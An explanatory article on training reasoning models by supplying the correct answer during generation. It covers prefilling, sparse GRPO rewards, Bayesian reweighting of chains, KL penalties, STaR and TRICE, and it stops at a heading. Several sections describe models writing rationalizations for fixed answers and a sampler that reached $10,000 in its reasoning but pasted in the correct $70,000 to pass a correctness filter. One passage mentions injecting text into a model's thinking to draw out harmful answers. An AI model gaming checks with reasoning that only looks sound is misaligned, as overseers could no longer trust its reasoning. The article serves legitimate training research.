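# Starting a reasoning model's response with the correct answer during training

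## What it means to start a response with the answer

Answer-prefix conditioning is a way to produce training data for reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The trainer takes a problem with a known answer, writes all or part of that answer at the start of the model's response, and lets the model continue. The trainer then uses the reasoning the model writes as training data.

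A model learns little from a problem it never solves. Starting its response with the correct answer is attractive because the model will then usually write reasoning that reaches that answer. This reasoning may be a real derivation, or it may be a rationalization, which justifies an answer already fixed. After training, the model has to solve new problems without being given the answer.

Most published experiments put the answer in the user's prompt rather than at the start of the response. They are still the best evidence available, but how far their results apply to answers placed in the response depends on how a model processes text.

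### How a model continues text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. The probability of a whole response is therefore the probability of its first token given the question, times the probability of its second token given the question and the first token, and so on.

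Chat models work the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that the software turns the conversation into one long sequence, which the model continues. Control tokens in the sequence mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model's output as a thinking process followed by a response, with a pair of special tokens around the thinking. The text between those tokens is the think block, and the reasoning in it is the model's chain, short for chain of thought. Reasoning models have a very strong tendency to open with a think block. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick "random" numbers, the small model Qwen3-0.6B produced the opening token first with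 probability 0.99965, while the probability of a bare digit was effectively zero.

A prefill is text that a developer places at the start of the model's turn for the model to continue. Anthropic's developer guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* gives an example in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour, and the developer begins the reply with a sentence ending in "it would be green because". The model has to continue from there, so it will give reasons for green. It would presumably have justified blue if the developer had written that instead.

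*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model produces a given opening by itself from the distribution of what follows that opening. Prefilling overrides the first and samples from the second, without changing the weights. With Olmo-3-7B, a base model that has had no training as a chat assistant, fixing two opening tokens (a full stop with a blank line after it, then "Okay") could raise accuracy to the level of the same model after reinforcement learning. Those two tokens hold no information about any answer, so if a prefilled answer improves a model's reasoning, some of the gain may come from the way the text opens rather than from the answer. A control run with an uninformative prefill would be needed to tell.

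Prefilling requires control over the raw sequence. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, but hosted services don't always offer it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support prefilling assistant messages, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

### Why unsolved problems teach nothing

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each token in a finished text more probable given the tokens before it. It minimizes the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens the trainer chooses to count, where p is the probability the model gives each token. When the texts come from the model itself, trainers usually sample several reasoning chains for each problem, use a correctness filter to discard those that end in a wrong answer, and fine-tune on the rest. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran this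 procedure in a loop and found that it stalls, because problems the model always gets wrong contribute no text.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning, has the same problem for a different reason. The trainer samples a group of responses to one question and gives each a reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each response's advantage is usually its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative one less probable.

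If one response in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct response has an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. This pushes the model strongly toward the one chain that worked. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

On hard problems, every response in a group usually fails. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and the samples are independent, the chance that all eight responses fail is 0.99 to the eighth power, or about 0.92, so about 92% of groups give no signal. Sampling more helps slowly. With 64 responses, eight times as many, the whole group still fails 53% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, groups of eight fail 99.2% of the time.

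*LANG* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to reasoning in several languages, describes this as a well-known problem of sparse rewards. *No Prompt Left Behind* (2026) adds that GRPO also ignores questions on which every response is correct. The best case is a mix of correct and incorrect responses. If some form of help raises the success rate to one in two, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses will be all correct or all incorrect.

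This limits how much help is useful in GRPO. A model that can copy a supplied answer will match it nearly every time, and a group of eight correct responses provides as little signal as a group of eight wrong ones. The correctness filter in fine-tuning weakens for the same reason. It was meant to select chains that reach the answer, but a chain that copies the answer can pass even if its reasoning doesn't lead there.

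### Where the answer stands, how much of it, and with what instruction

A trainer who wants to supply the answer has three places to put it.

The most common place for the answer is the user's prompt. The prompt gives the problem, then the answer, then a request for reasoning, and the model starts its response as usual. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this format in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. Zelikman and colleagues also use it for multiple-choice questions, marking the correct option in the prompt.

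The second place to put the answer is at the start of the visible response. Hugging Face notes that, with a reasoning model, prefilling the ordinary content of a reply closes the think block before generation starts. The model can then no longer reason inside the block, and it writes an explanation after the answer has been stated. This does not affect models without a think block. Zelikman and colleagues used a similar layout in their arithmetic experiments, placing the correct sum after the word "Target", directly before the model's working.

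The last option is to put the answer in the first line of the think block. The software prefills the reasoning field with the answer and leaves the block open, so the answer reads like the model's own earlier reasoning. The model's response to this is hard to predict. Yang and colleagues inserted unhelpful text into the thinking of several open models and found that the models tended to continue along the same lines, even when the text was about an entirely different question. Yet *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) reports that models often expressed doubt about a complete correct solution inserted into their thinking, kept reasoning at length, or discarded it.

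Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, had the same problem when they inserted hints into half-written chains. The model would close the think block immediately, or start the next paragraph with "Wait" or "Actually" and return to its previous line of reasoning. They rewrote each hint in the model's own style, beginning with a statement that the reasoning was unfinished. They also blocked the closing marker and a list of pivot words for the next 200 tokens. Some hints still had no effect. So a model's reasoning may not use a prefilled answer even though it is in the context.

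A supplied answer probably does not behave identically in all three positions, but no published study appears to compare them directly for training. The closest is *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), which supplies identical stored chains either inside the model's own think block or as text in a user message, but only when the model answers, not during training. The two layouts also differ in whether the evidence comes before or after the chain, so the comparison does not isolate position. Work by Yang and colleagues, also without training, gives another hint that position matters. They tried to draw harmful answers out of models by inserting text into their thinking, and the smallest models were the least susceptible. When the attack came through the user's message instead, this trend reversed in one model family.

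The amount of help given to the model also varies. The most is a full worked solution, and the least is a hint that leaves out the answer. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the model the correct answer, has it write an abstract cue, and adds the cue only for problems that no sampled response has solved. Two other options fall between a full solution and a hint. The model can be given only the final answer, which is the main case for this subject, or a partial solution prefix, which is the opening of a correct solution that the model then continues.

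The wording of the prompt also matters. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues asked for reasoning that arrives at the answer shown. Training on that reasoning led to scores 16.2 percentage points lower on a mathematics test than training on answer-blind chains, which are written from the question alone. When they kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction, the gap shrank to about one point with the more neutral wordings. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) appends its hints to the question with no introduction, because a line such as "Here is a hint to help you" led models to write "Given the hint, ..." in their reasoning.

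A pure prefill has no separate instruction, so its wording has to indicate how the model should use the answer. The natural continuation of "The answer is 408 because" is a justification, while that of "The answer should come out as 408; working it out from the start" is a derivation. Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt throughout their experiment, so it is an open question whether the second wording protects a prefilled chain as well as a neutral instruction protects a prompted one.

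### The text used for training can differ from the text used for generation

In every version of the technique, the model writes the chain c with both the question x and the answer tokens a available. The chain is therefore answer-conditioned, meaning it is sampled from p(c | x, a), regardless of where the answer appeared. Training is a separate step, in which the trainer can present the model with a different text.

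The distinction matters because the finished model must sample from p(c | x), with no answer in the context. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study models that write reasoning for a response they have been shown. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, they call the gap between these two distributions a train-inference mismatch.

What the model learns depends on whether the answer stays in the training text and, if it does, whether its tokens count toward the loss. Trainers routinely leave some tokens out of the loss. For example, *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) compares a model trained on its entire output with one whose training excludes the think block's tokens from the loss. A trainer who prefills the answer might instead want to exclude the answer's tokens and count the reasoning.

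For the problem 17 × 24, the trainer prefills "The answer is 408." and the model continues, "Twenty 24s are 480, three 24s are 72, and 480 − 72 = 408." There are three ways to use this text in training.

| Answer tokens | Text the model starts from | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and trained on | What is 17 × 24? | The answer is 408. Twenty 24s are 480, three 24s are 72, and 480 − 72 = 408. |
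| Kept, but excluded from the loss | What is 17 × 24? The answer is 408. | Twenty 24s are 480, three 24s are 72, and 480 − 72 = 408. |
| Removed | What is 17 × 24? | Twenty 24s are 480, three 24s are 72, and 480 − 72 = 408. |

If the answer tokens stay in the response and count toward the loss, the loss is −log p(a | x) − log p(c | x, a). The first term rewards the model for producing 408 straight after the question, before any partial product, so the model learns to state an answer and reason afterwards. Given 18 × 23, it will open with a number. If that number is 404 instead of the correct 414, every later token has the error in its context, and the working can either contradict the opening answer or introduce mistakes to match it. A large model may be able to multiply two-digit numbers correctly without working, but its opening answer to a problem that needs two pages of working is a guess.

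If the response still starts with the answer but the loss excludes the answer's tokens, only −log p(c | x, a) remains, and the model learns to reason given an answer. It should write a good chain when given both 18 × 23 and 414. This training never covers the case where the model is given only 18 × 23, so there it relies on whatever ability it had before.

Starting the response with the answer is a poor way to train a model to solve problems, though it is a sensible way to train one that writes reasoning for other models. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a model from the Qwen family this way on 10,000 conversations. Wang put everything except the reasoning in the input, including the answer, and computed the loss only on the reasoning. Wang then gave this generator answers from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and trained a smaller student model on the reasoning the generator wrote for those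 answers.

The student scored 68.3% on the programming test HumanEval+ and 59.5% on another, MBPP+. A student trained on Fable 5's own reasoning with the same answers scored 64.6% and 52.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the comparison student's HumanEval+ score ranged from 33.5% to 66.5% during training, so the lead on that test means little. Still, the results suggest that reasoning written to fit a given answer can be usable training material, at least for code and when the generator has learned to imitate real chains. Wang's student started from the conversation without the answer, so it belongs in the last row of the table.

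Trainers usually remove the answer, as Zelikman and colleagues and Lee and colleagues do. The loss becomes −log p(c | x), computed on a chain that came from p(c | x, a), so the model learns to produce from the question alone a chain that it wrote after seeing the answer. This looks harmless in the 17 × 24 example, where every step follows from the question and the steps before it. But the model could also have continued the prefill with "Check: 408 ÷ 17 = 24, so the product is 408." That chain is true and ends in the right answer, so the correctness filter keeps it. Once the trainer deletes the prefill, the training text begins by dividing 408, a number that the question does not contain. Fine-tuning then pushes the model to produce 408 in its first few tokens without deriving it, which is the habit from the first row of the table, even though the trainer has removed the line that announced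 the answer.

Some evidence suggests that models learn to state the answer early. Lee and colleagues counted how often a model stated its final answer within the first fifth of its thinking on test problems with no answer shown. The student trained on answer-conditioned chains did so in 48.7% of its outputs, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on answer-blind chains.

The same choice arises in reinforcement learning. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to reason about images with tools, adds a hint to the end of a hard question while the model generates its responses. It then removes the hint from the input for the weight update and keeps the responses. Answer-prefix conditioning has the same deletion step, but *Beacon* carries less of the risk because its hints leave out the final answer. *ADHint* (2025), whose hints are opening pieces of a solution, takes a middle way between counting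 the supplied tokens fully and skipping them. It limits how much the hint's tokens contribute to each update, and an intermediate limit worked best overall in its tests.

A pipeline can end up in one of these cases by accident. Trainers commonly compute the loss on the assistant's whole turn but not on the user's prompt. An answer in the prompt therefore serves only as context, unless someone deletes it. If someone moves the answer to the start of the response, the model also learns to write it, unless they also mask it from the loss or delete it.

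Deleting the answer afterward is also messier when it was a prefill. Without the prefill, a chain that continues from "The answer is 408 because" starts in the middle of a sentence, and one that opens with "To confirm this" refers to missing text. An auditor can spot these leftovers. If the chain reads smoothly without the prefill, the training file contains a question followed by correct reasoning, in the same format as answer-blind data, and an auditor can tell the two apart only from the record of how the chains were generated.

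## Why seeing the answer changes which reasoning is sampled

Deleting the answer from the training text doesn't change the reasoning chain, so what the finished model learns depends on which chains the model wrote while the answer was visible. A correct proof using only Bayes' rule shows that, under idealized sampling, chains written with the answer visible are better on average than chains written without it. But a model with the answer in its context may not sample this way.

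### Chains gain probability in proportion to their success rate

Start with a model that has no help. Given a question x, it writes a chain c with probability p(c | x), and then an answer. Let s(c) be the probability that the answer it writes after chain c is the correct one. (Papers on this subject usually write z for the chain and y for the answer.) The average of s over the chains the model writes is its overall success rate on the question:

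μ = Σ p(c | x) s(c)

Now suppose someone samples a chain and an answer, and tells you only that the answer was correct. How likely is it that the chain was c? The probability of writing c and then answering correctly is p(c | x) s(c), and the probability of answering correctly by any route is μ. Bayes' rule divides the one by the other:

p(c | x, correct) = p(c | x) × s(c) / μ

The prior over reasoning chains is p(c | x), and the posterior is the distribution over chains given that the answer was correct. Conditioning on a correct answer multiplies each chain's probability by s(c)/μ, where s(c) is the chain's chance of leading to the correct answer and μ is the average of s(c) under the prior. A chain with twice the average chance becomes twice as probable, and a chain that never leads to the answer gets probability zero.

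The posterior is the distribution of reasoning chains we get if the model samples from the question alone and we keep only the chains that reach the correct answer. At a success rate of μ, getting one such chain takes 1/μ attempts on average, or a thousand attempts if μ is 0.1%. Showing the model the answer might yield such a chain on the first attempt.

The average of s also rises. Under the posterior it is Σ p(c | x) s(c)² / μ, which is the prior average of s² divided by μ. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, this comes to

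μ + Var(s) / μ

A variance is never negative, so the average cannot fall. *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula to justify showing a model the answer during training. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the same claim as an inequality, which does not give the size of the gain.

The size of the increase depends on how much the chance of success varies between chains. If every chain has the same chance, the variance is zero and seeing the answer doesn't change any chain's probability. If each chain either always or never leads to the answer, so that s is always 0 or 1, the variance is μ(1 − μ) and the average rises to 1. If no chain can reach the answer, μ is zero and the posterior is undefined. The argument therefore covers problems the model solves very rarely, but not problems it could never solve, because reweighting cannot give probability to a chain that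 had none.

### Leading to the answer is not the same as being sound

A model might write three kinds of reasoning chain for a multiple-choice question. Some are sound derivations, though these occasionally end in a slip. Others narrow the options to two and then pick one without giving a reason. The rest are flawed and reach the right answer only by luck.

| Kind of chain | Prior share | s | Prior share × s | Posterior share |
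|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.40 |
| Unsupported guess | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.44 |
| Flawed | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.00 | | μ = 0.225 | 1.00 |

The variance of s is about 0.082, so the average of s rises from 0.225 to 0.225 + 0.082/0.225, or 0.59. Sound derivations are four times as common as before. But guesses are now the largest group, because they were originally twice as common as sound derivations and succeed more than half as often. A dataset of these chains would contain only correct answers, but 60% of the reasoning would not be sound.

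Repeating the process helps under two favourable assumptions, that fine-tuning reproduces the posterior exactly and that each kind of chain keeps its value of s. The next round then gives shares of 0.61, 0.38 and 0.01. The share of guesses now falls because their success rate of 0.5 is below the new average. But if the trainer reuses a question, the model may memorize the guess that happened to be right. That guess then succeeds every time, so later rounds no longer remove it.

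Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness*, work out when conditioning on the answer improves something other than s. They prove that, for any quality u that can be scored for each chain, the posterior average of u equals its prior average plus Cov(s, u)/μ. The covariance Cov(s, u) is positive when chains with more of u also tend to succeed more often. They wanted chains that were both correct and short, and they point out that a harsh enough length penalty makes the covariance negative, so conditioning on the answer lowers the average score.

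The same formula applies to soundness. In the example, the covariance between s and soundness is 0.0675, which accounts for the rise from 0.10 to 0.40. If the answer key is wrong, sound derivations have a success rate near zero, so the covariance is negative and conditioning on the recorded answer makes them less likely to be sampled.

### Why posterior samples are the right training data

Posterior chains have a second attraction, which concerns the weight update itself. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises a quantity fastest. A trainer wants to raise log μ, the log-probability of a correct answer. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, use the identity

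∇ log μ = Σ p(c | x, correct) ∇ log p(c | x)

The derivation starts from ∇ log μ = ∇μ / μ. Because μ is the sum of p(c | x) s(c) over c, its gradient is the sum of s(c) ∇p(c | x), and ∇p(c | x) equals p(c | x) ∇ log p(c | x). Dividing by μ therefore gives a sum in which each ∇ log p(c | x) is weighted by p(c | x) s(c) / μ, which is the posterior.

The right-hand side corresponds to sampling chains from the posterior, deleting the answer from the input, and taking an ordinary fine-tuning step on the chains given only the question. So if the chains are true posterior samples, removing the answer before training is correct, and the average step points in the direction that most improves the model's success rate when it isn't shown the answer.

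Phan and colleagues assume that each chain determines its answer, so s(c) is 0 or 1 and does not change with the weights. Without that assumption, the trainer must also teach the model to write the answer after the chain. The identity also holds only for the current weights. Each update changes the model's posterior, so chains sampled once at the start come from the old posterior.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that filtering and reinforcement learning also follow this gradient but scale it differently. Fine-tuning on chains that pass a correctness filter multiplies it by μ, the model's chance of solving the question, and GRPO multiplies it by √(μ/(1 − μ)). Both factors shrink on hard questions. A question the model solves 1% of the time gets one fiftieth of the weight of a question it solves half the time under filtering, and about a tenth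 under GRPO. Training on one posterior sample per question gives the two questions equal weight. This is the best theoretical case for conditioning on the answer, since the reason for doing so is to learn from hard questions.

All of this requires posterior samples. Phan and colleagues state that one cannot draw them directly, and their algorithm approximates them by keeping earlier correct chains in memory.

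### What the model samples when it sees the answer

The distribution of answer-conditioned chains, p(c | x, a), can differ from p(c | x, correct), although the proofs in *RAVR* and *ExPO* treat the two as equal. In the first case, the model reads the answer before writing the chain. In the second, it writes the chain before the answer. A language model learns each order from texts that have that order, and nothing in its training forces the two to be consistent. A textbook that states a result and then explains it tends to give a short, clean justification, while someone still looking for the result writes false starts and corrections.

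Lin and colleagues encountered this difference when they put the answer in the user's prompt. They describe the resulting reasoning as concise and direct, unlike the model's ordinary exploratory thinking, so they told the model to write a first-person monologue as if solving the problem for the first time, without mentioning the answer. Training often became unstable without this instruction. The instruction makes the chains look more like ones written without seeing the answer, but it does not make their probabilities follow Bayes' rule. It also removes the phrases that might help an auditor recognize a rationalization.

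Several of these papers acknowledge the gap. Zhou, Li and colleagues, who also put the answer in the prompt, note in their proof that the model cannot directly generate from the conditional distribution that Bayes' rule introduces. Chen and colleagues call their answer-prompted sampler an engineering approximation. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) similarly notes that prompted chains in general are not guaranteed to match the posterior.

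Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed defence of the shortcut in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*. They argue that if the answer precedes the chain, every token of the chain can depend on the question, the answer and the earlier reasoning, the same information an ideal posterior sampler would use. They concede that the answer sits at a different position in the sequence and cannot depend on the reasoning after it. Their argument shows that the model has access to this information, but not that it uses the information as Bayes' rule requires.

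Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that a model shown the answer often doesn't sample from the true posterior over reasoning chains. They measured how much each token's probability changed when the prompt announced that it contained the correct answer. They followed the announcement with the real answer, a random whole number or nothing, and report that the pattern of changes was very similar in all three cases. Under a true posterior, the pattern should depend heavily on the number given, because chains that end in 408 differ from chains that end in 731. Much of the change must therefore be a response to the announcement itself.

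Announcing an answer helped even when the answer was left blank. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 40.8% with ordinary reasoning and 46.2% when the model always took the most probable next token under the blank-answer prompt. Accuracy increased as the prompt became more informative, so the content had some effect, but the improvement may owe little to the answer, as with the uninformative prefill that raised Olmo's accuracy. These tests changed only how the model generated text, not its weights.

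A chain can also raise s by stating the answer without working it out. Since s(c) is the chance of a correct answer after the chain, a chain containing the sentence "so the result is 408" has an s close to 1 whatever else it contains. The true posterior limits how common such chains can become. Because s cannot exceed 1, no chain's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/μ, which is about 4.4 in the worked example. If the model rarely states the answer without working it out when it sees only the question, such chains remain fairly rare. The limit is weakest on the hardest problems. On a question with a success rate of 0.1%, a chain's probability can grow by a factor of up to 1,000.

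A model that can read the answer has no such limit. Suppose on the multiple-choice question it wrote a sound derivation 10% of the time and copied the answer into an argument that didn't support it the other 90%. The average of s would be 0.99, compared with 0.59 under the posterior, with no more sound reasoning than before. So a high s after showing the model the answer is not evidence that its chains resemble the posterior.

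The shortcut can still work in practice. Lin and colleagues took 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all eight attempts, put the answer in the prompt and asked for the reasoning. A GPT-5 judge accepted more than half of the resulting chains as logically coherent and free of any sign that the model had seen the answer. One question was which renewable energy source has the highest capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant delivers. The model chose hydroelectric power on its own. When the prompt included the correct answer, geothermal, it reasoned that water supply varies by season while a geothermal plant can run continuously.

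That is a real reason, and the model evidently had not found it without help. But a fluent rationalization could also pass, because the judge assessed only how the text read. Supplying a wrong answer, such as hydroelectric power, would be a useful control. If the judge accepted an equally coherent case for that answer, its approval would be little evidence of whether the model had derived its answers.

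### Penalizing distance from answer-blind reasoning

One response is to penalize the answer-conditioned sampler for writing chains that the model would not write from the question alone. Call the sampler q. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log[q(c)/p(c | x)] over the chains that q writes. It is zero when the two distributions match and large when q writes chains that are very improbable given only the question. For any sampler,

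log μ ≥ (average of log s(c) under q) − KL(q ‖ p)

Trainers maximize the right-hand side. The first term rewards chains that lead to the answer, and the second is the penalty. Zhou, Liu and colleagues show that the two sides differ by exactly the KL divergence from q to the true posterior, so the best sampler is the posterior.

In the worked example, the posterior scores log 0.225, or about −1.49. Suppose we add a chain that states the correct answer with no argument, and the unaided model writes it with probability 0.001. A sampler that always wrote this chain would get a perfect first term of 0 and a penalty of 6.9. With the penalty at full strength, its score would be −6.9, so copying the answer would score worse than sampling from the posterior.

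However, if the trainer multiplies the penalty by β, the best sampler gives each chain a probability proportional to p(c | x) s(c)^(1/β), which is the posterior only when β is 1. At β = 0.01, the exponent is 100. A sound derivation with s(c) = 0.9 then has its probability multiplied by about 0.00003 before normalization, while the bare answer, with s(c) = 1, is multiplied by 1. As a result, the best sampler writes the bare answer more than 99% of the time.

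Even at full strength, training may not reach the optimum. Zhou, Liu and colleagues placed the answer between the question and the think block. After pilot runs behaved unexpectedly, they warned that a sampler trained on this objective can collapse and leak answer tokens into its reasoning. They therefore reversed the direction of the divergence, training the sampler to imitate chains written from the question alone, weighted by how often each leads to a correct answer. These chains cannot contain a copied answer because the model wrote them without seeing it. But if none of them leads to a correct answer, every weight is zero and the sampler learns nothing from that question, which is the problem that showing the answer was supposed to solve.

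Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) raise another objection in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*. It comes from experiments with a literal answer prefix, where the answer stands in the assistant's own turn, directly before the think block. They argue that the penalty keeps the sampler away from chains the unaided model would hardly ever write, but does not make it cover all the chains that model often writes. Training can then miss bad habits in the chains left out, and those habits can return when the model works alone. They therefore sample some training chains from the question alone and the rest with the answer prefix, and optimize an equal mixture of the two distributions.

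A more basic limit is that the penalty measures agreement between the two distributions, so changing either one can lower it. In Lin and colleagues' version, the penalty also pulls the question-only distribution toward the answer-conditioned one. If the sampler opens its chains by stating 408, the unaided model can reduce the divergence by learning to open with 408 as well. *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) treats the answer-conditioned model as an ideal teacher and trains the question-only model to match it, so the question-only model can learn the teacher's faults along with its skill. The method offers some protection because the question-only model writes the chains and proposes the next tokens. The teacher, which sees the answer appended to the question, only supplies probabilities for those tokens.

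Experimental support for the penalty is mixed. When Lin and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of their method, results on mathematics improved slightly. They suggest that on such problems, seeing the answer helps the model catch errors but adds little else, so its reasoning is already similar with and without the answer.

Chen and colleagues add a filter for leaked answers. They strip the final answer from each answer-conditioned chain, then measure how probable the correct answer is when the model is given only the question and that chain. The chain is rewarded only if it beats the average of the chains the model generates without being given the answer. This removes reasoning that helps only a reader who already has the answer, but not chains that state the answer halfway through, because such chains score very well on s, which the filter measures. Chen and colleagues accept that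 their safeguards cannot completely stop a model from finding shortcuts that only look like logic.

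## Fine-tuning on reasoning written toward a known answer

The penalties and leak filters above are recent. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method that much later work builds on, used neither. Zelikman and colleagues showed a model the answer to each problem it had failed and kept the new reasoning if it ended in that answer. They then trained the model on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt.

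### The STaR loop

Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a large set of problems that came with answers but no reasoning. They also wrote a few worked examples to show the model what reasoning should look like. One round of STaR goes as follows:

1. The model attempts every problem from the question alone, with the worked examples in its prompt. It always takes the most probable next token, so each problem gets one attempt.
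2. For each problem the model got wrong, the trainer adds the correct answer and has the model write new reasoning and a final answer.
3. The correctness filter discards every chain, from either step, that ends in a wrong answer.
4. The trainer deletes the supplied answers, so the problems from step 2 look just like the ones the model solved unaided.
5. The trainer fine-tunes the original GPT-J on the remaining chains and uses the resulting model for the next round.

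The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Going back to the original model each time is meant to limit overfitting.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 2 rationalization, but "the rescue step" is more neutral, since some of its chains may be sound derivations. Step 4 also mattered, because when the researchers left some of the supplied answers in the training text to keep the model from forgetting how to use them, it seemed to learn that the final answer always matches the supplied one, even when its reasoning supported a different answer.

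For CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the prompt marked the correct option. The arithmetic version was closer to starting the response with the answer, because it gave the correct sum after "Target:". The model then wrote its column-by-column working, called a scratchpad, and repeated the sum at the end. GPT-J is not a chat model, so no marker separated the prompt from the response.

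Arithmetic showed the most dramatic gain. GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit addition and reached 32% after one round with the rescue step. Without that step, it learned in stages, and was generally poor at sums of one length until it could do the length below. With it, the model learned several lengths at once. The results on the other two tasks were less even. (GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.)

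| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without the rescue step | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with the rescue step | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Training problems solved unaided, last round | 78.2% | 28.2% |
| Training problems added by rescue, last round | 8.5% | 0.5% |

### Why the rescue step helped on some tasks and not others

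The last two rows of the table explain most of the difference. On CommonsenseQA, the model failed 21.8% of the training questions in the last round, and showing it the answer recovered about two in five of those. On GSM8K, it failed 71.8%, and showing it the answer recovered fewer than one in a hundred of those, or about 37 problems in a training set of 7,473. The rescue step added so little to the GSM8K training data that it could hardly improve the model.

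Even the small gain on GSM8K is doubtful. The 0.6-point difference is eight of the test's 1,319 problems, and the run with the rescue step also had ten more rounds of training.

GPT-J could fail a problem even when it was given the answer. It had learned from its worked examples to calculate step by step and report the result. A weak model may not be able to work out which quantities to multiply just from knowing that the result should be 42, so its working probably ended at some other number, and the filter removed it.

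Addition is different because the answer contains most of the working. For 57 + 68, the scratchpad builds up the result from the right, as 5, then 25, then 125. The supplied answer already contains those digits, so the model only has to work out the carries. The scratchpad format also allows only one correct working for each sum, so a correct scratchpad is the same text whether or not the model was given the answer. This is the best case for the technique, and few real problems are like it.

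On CommonsenseQA, a model can justify the marked option in a sentence or two. This makes it easy to produce reasoning for questions the model first got wrong, but it also makes checking the final answer a weaker filter for bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found faulty reasoning among chains with correct answers, and they warn that tasks that are easy to guess correctly, such as yes-or-no decisions, produce many poor chains.

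The 3.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA came from runs that kept the worked examples in the text during fine-tuning. Without them, the rescue step raised accuracy by 9 points, from 60.9% to 69.9%. The worked examples and the rescued chains apparently provided some of the same benefit.

Rescue also indirectly raised the share of training questions that the model solved unaided, from 69.7% in the run without rescue to 78.2% in the run with it. Some of that increase may be real improvement, but the model attempts the same questions every round, so it could also have been reciting rescued chains that it had memorized.

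### TRICE replaces answer-conditioned chains as the model improves

Phan and colleagues designed TRICE in 2023 to follow the posterior gradient described earlier, which requires sampling chains as if from the model's own successful attempts. They first tried training a separate sampler that was given the answer. In one run, it learned to write nearly the same reasoning as the unaided model and then paste in the correct answer at the end. The KL divergence between the sampler and the unaided model was about 0.61 for the reasoning and 42.5 for the final answer section. On a problem about the profit from renovating a house, the sampler's reasoning reached a loss of $10,000, but its final answer was the correct $70,000, so a correctness filter would have accepted the chain.

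TRICE avoids relying on such a sampler for long. It keeps a memory with one chain for each training question. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, Phan and colleagues filled the memory using a literal answer prefix: the model's answer began "The answer is", followed by the correct answer and "Let's think step by step." Training then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of questions, and have the current model attempt each one without seeing the answer.
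2. If an attempt is correct, store its chain in place of the old one. If not, keep the old chain.
3. Update the model on the stored chains that end in the correct answer, skipping questions that have none.

This is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that can't be sampled directly. In general, the algorithm accepts a new chain with probability min(1, s(new)/s(old)), where s is again the probability that a chain leads to the correct answer. When s can only be 0 or 1, as Phan and colleagues assume, the rule reduces to accepting every correct attempt. Repeating this step brings the stored chains closer to the posterior, so the answer-conditioned chains serve only as starting points.

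How long a placeholder lasts depends on how often the model solves the question unaided. In the BIG-Bench Hard runs, each question came up about 107 times during training. If the model's success rate on a question stayed at 1%, the original chain would have about a one-in-three chance of still being there at the end of the run. Reasoning written toward the answer therefore lasts longest on hard questions, where it is also more likely to be a rationalization.

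TRICE can also learn from failed attempts. Because the probabilities of all chains sum to 1, the average of ∇ log p(c | x) over the chains a model writes is zero. Subtracting β times the new attempt's gradient therefore leaves the expected update unchanged but can make it less noisy. Phan and colleagues set β to an estimate of the current success rate. At β = 0.9, a correct attempt gets a weight of 0.1. After a wrong attempt, the update raises the probability of the stored chain with a weight of 1 and lowers that of the wrong chain with a weight of 0.9.

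### What TRICE found wrong with STaR

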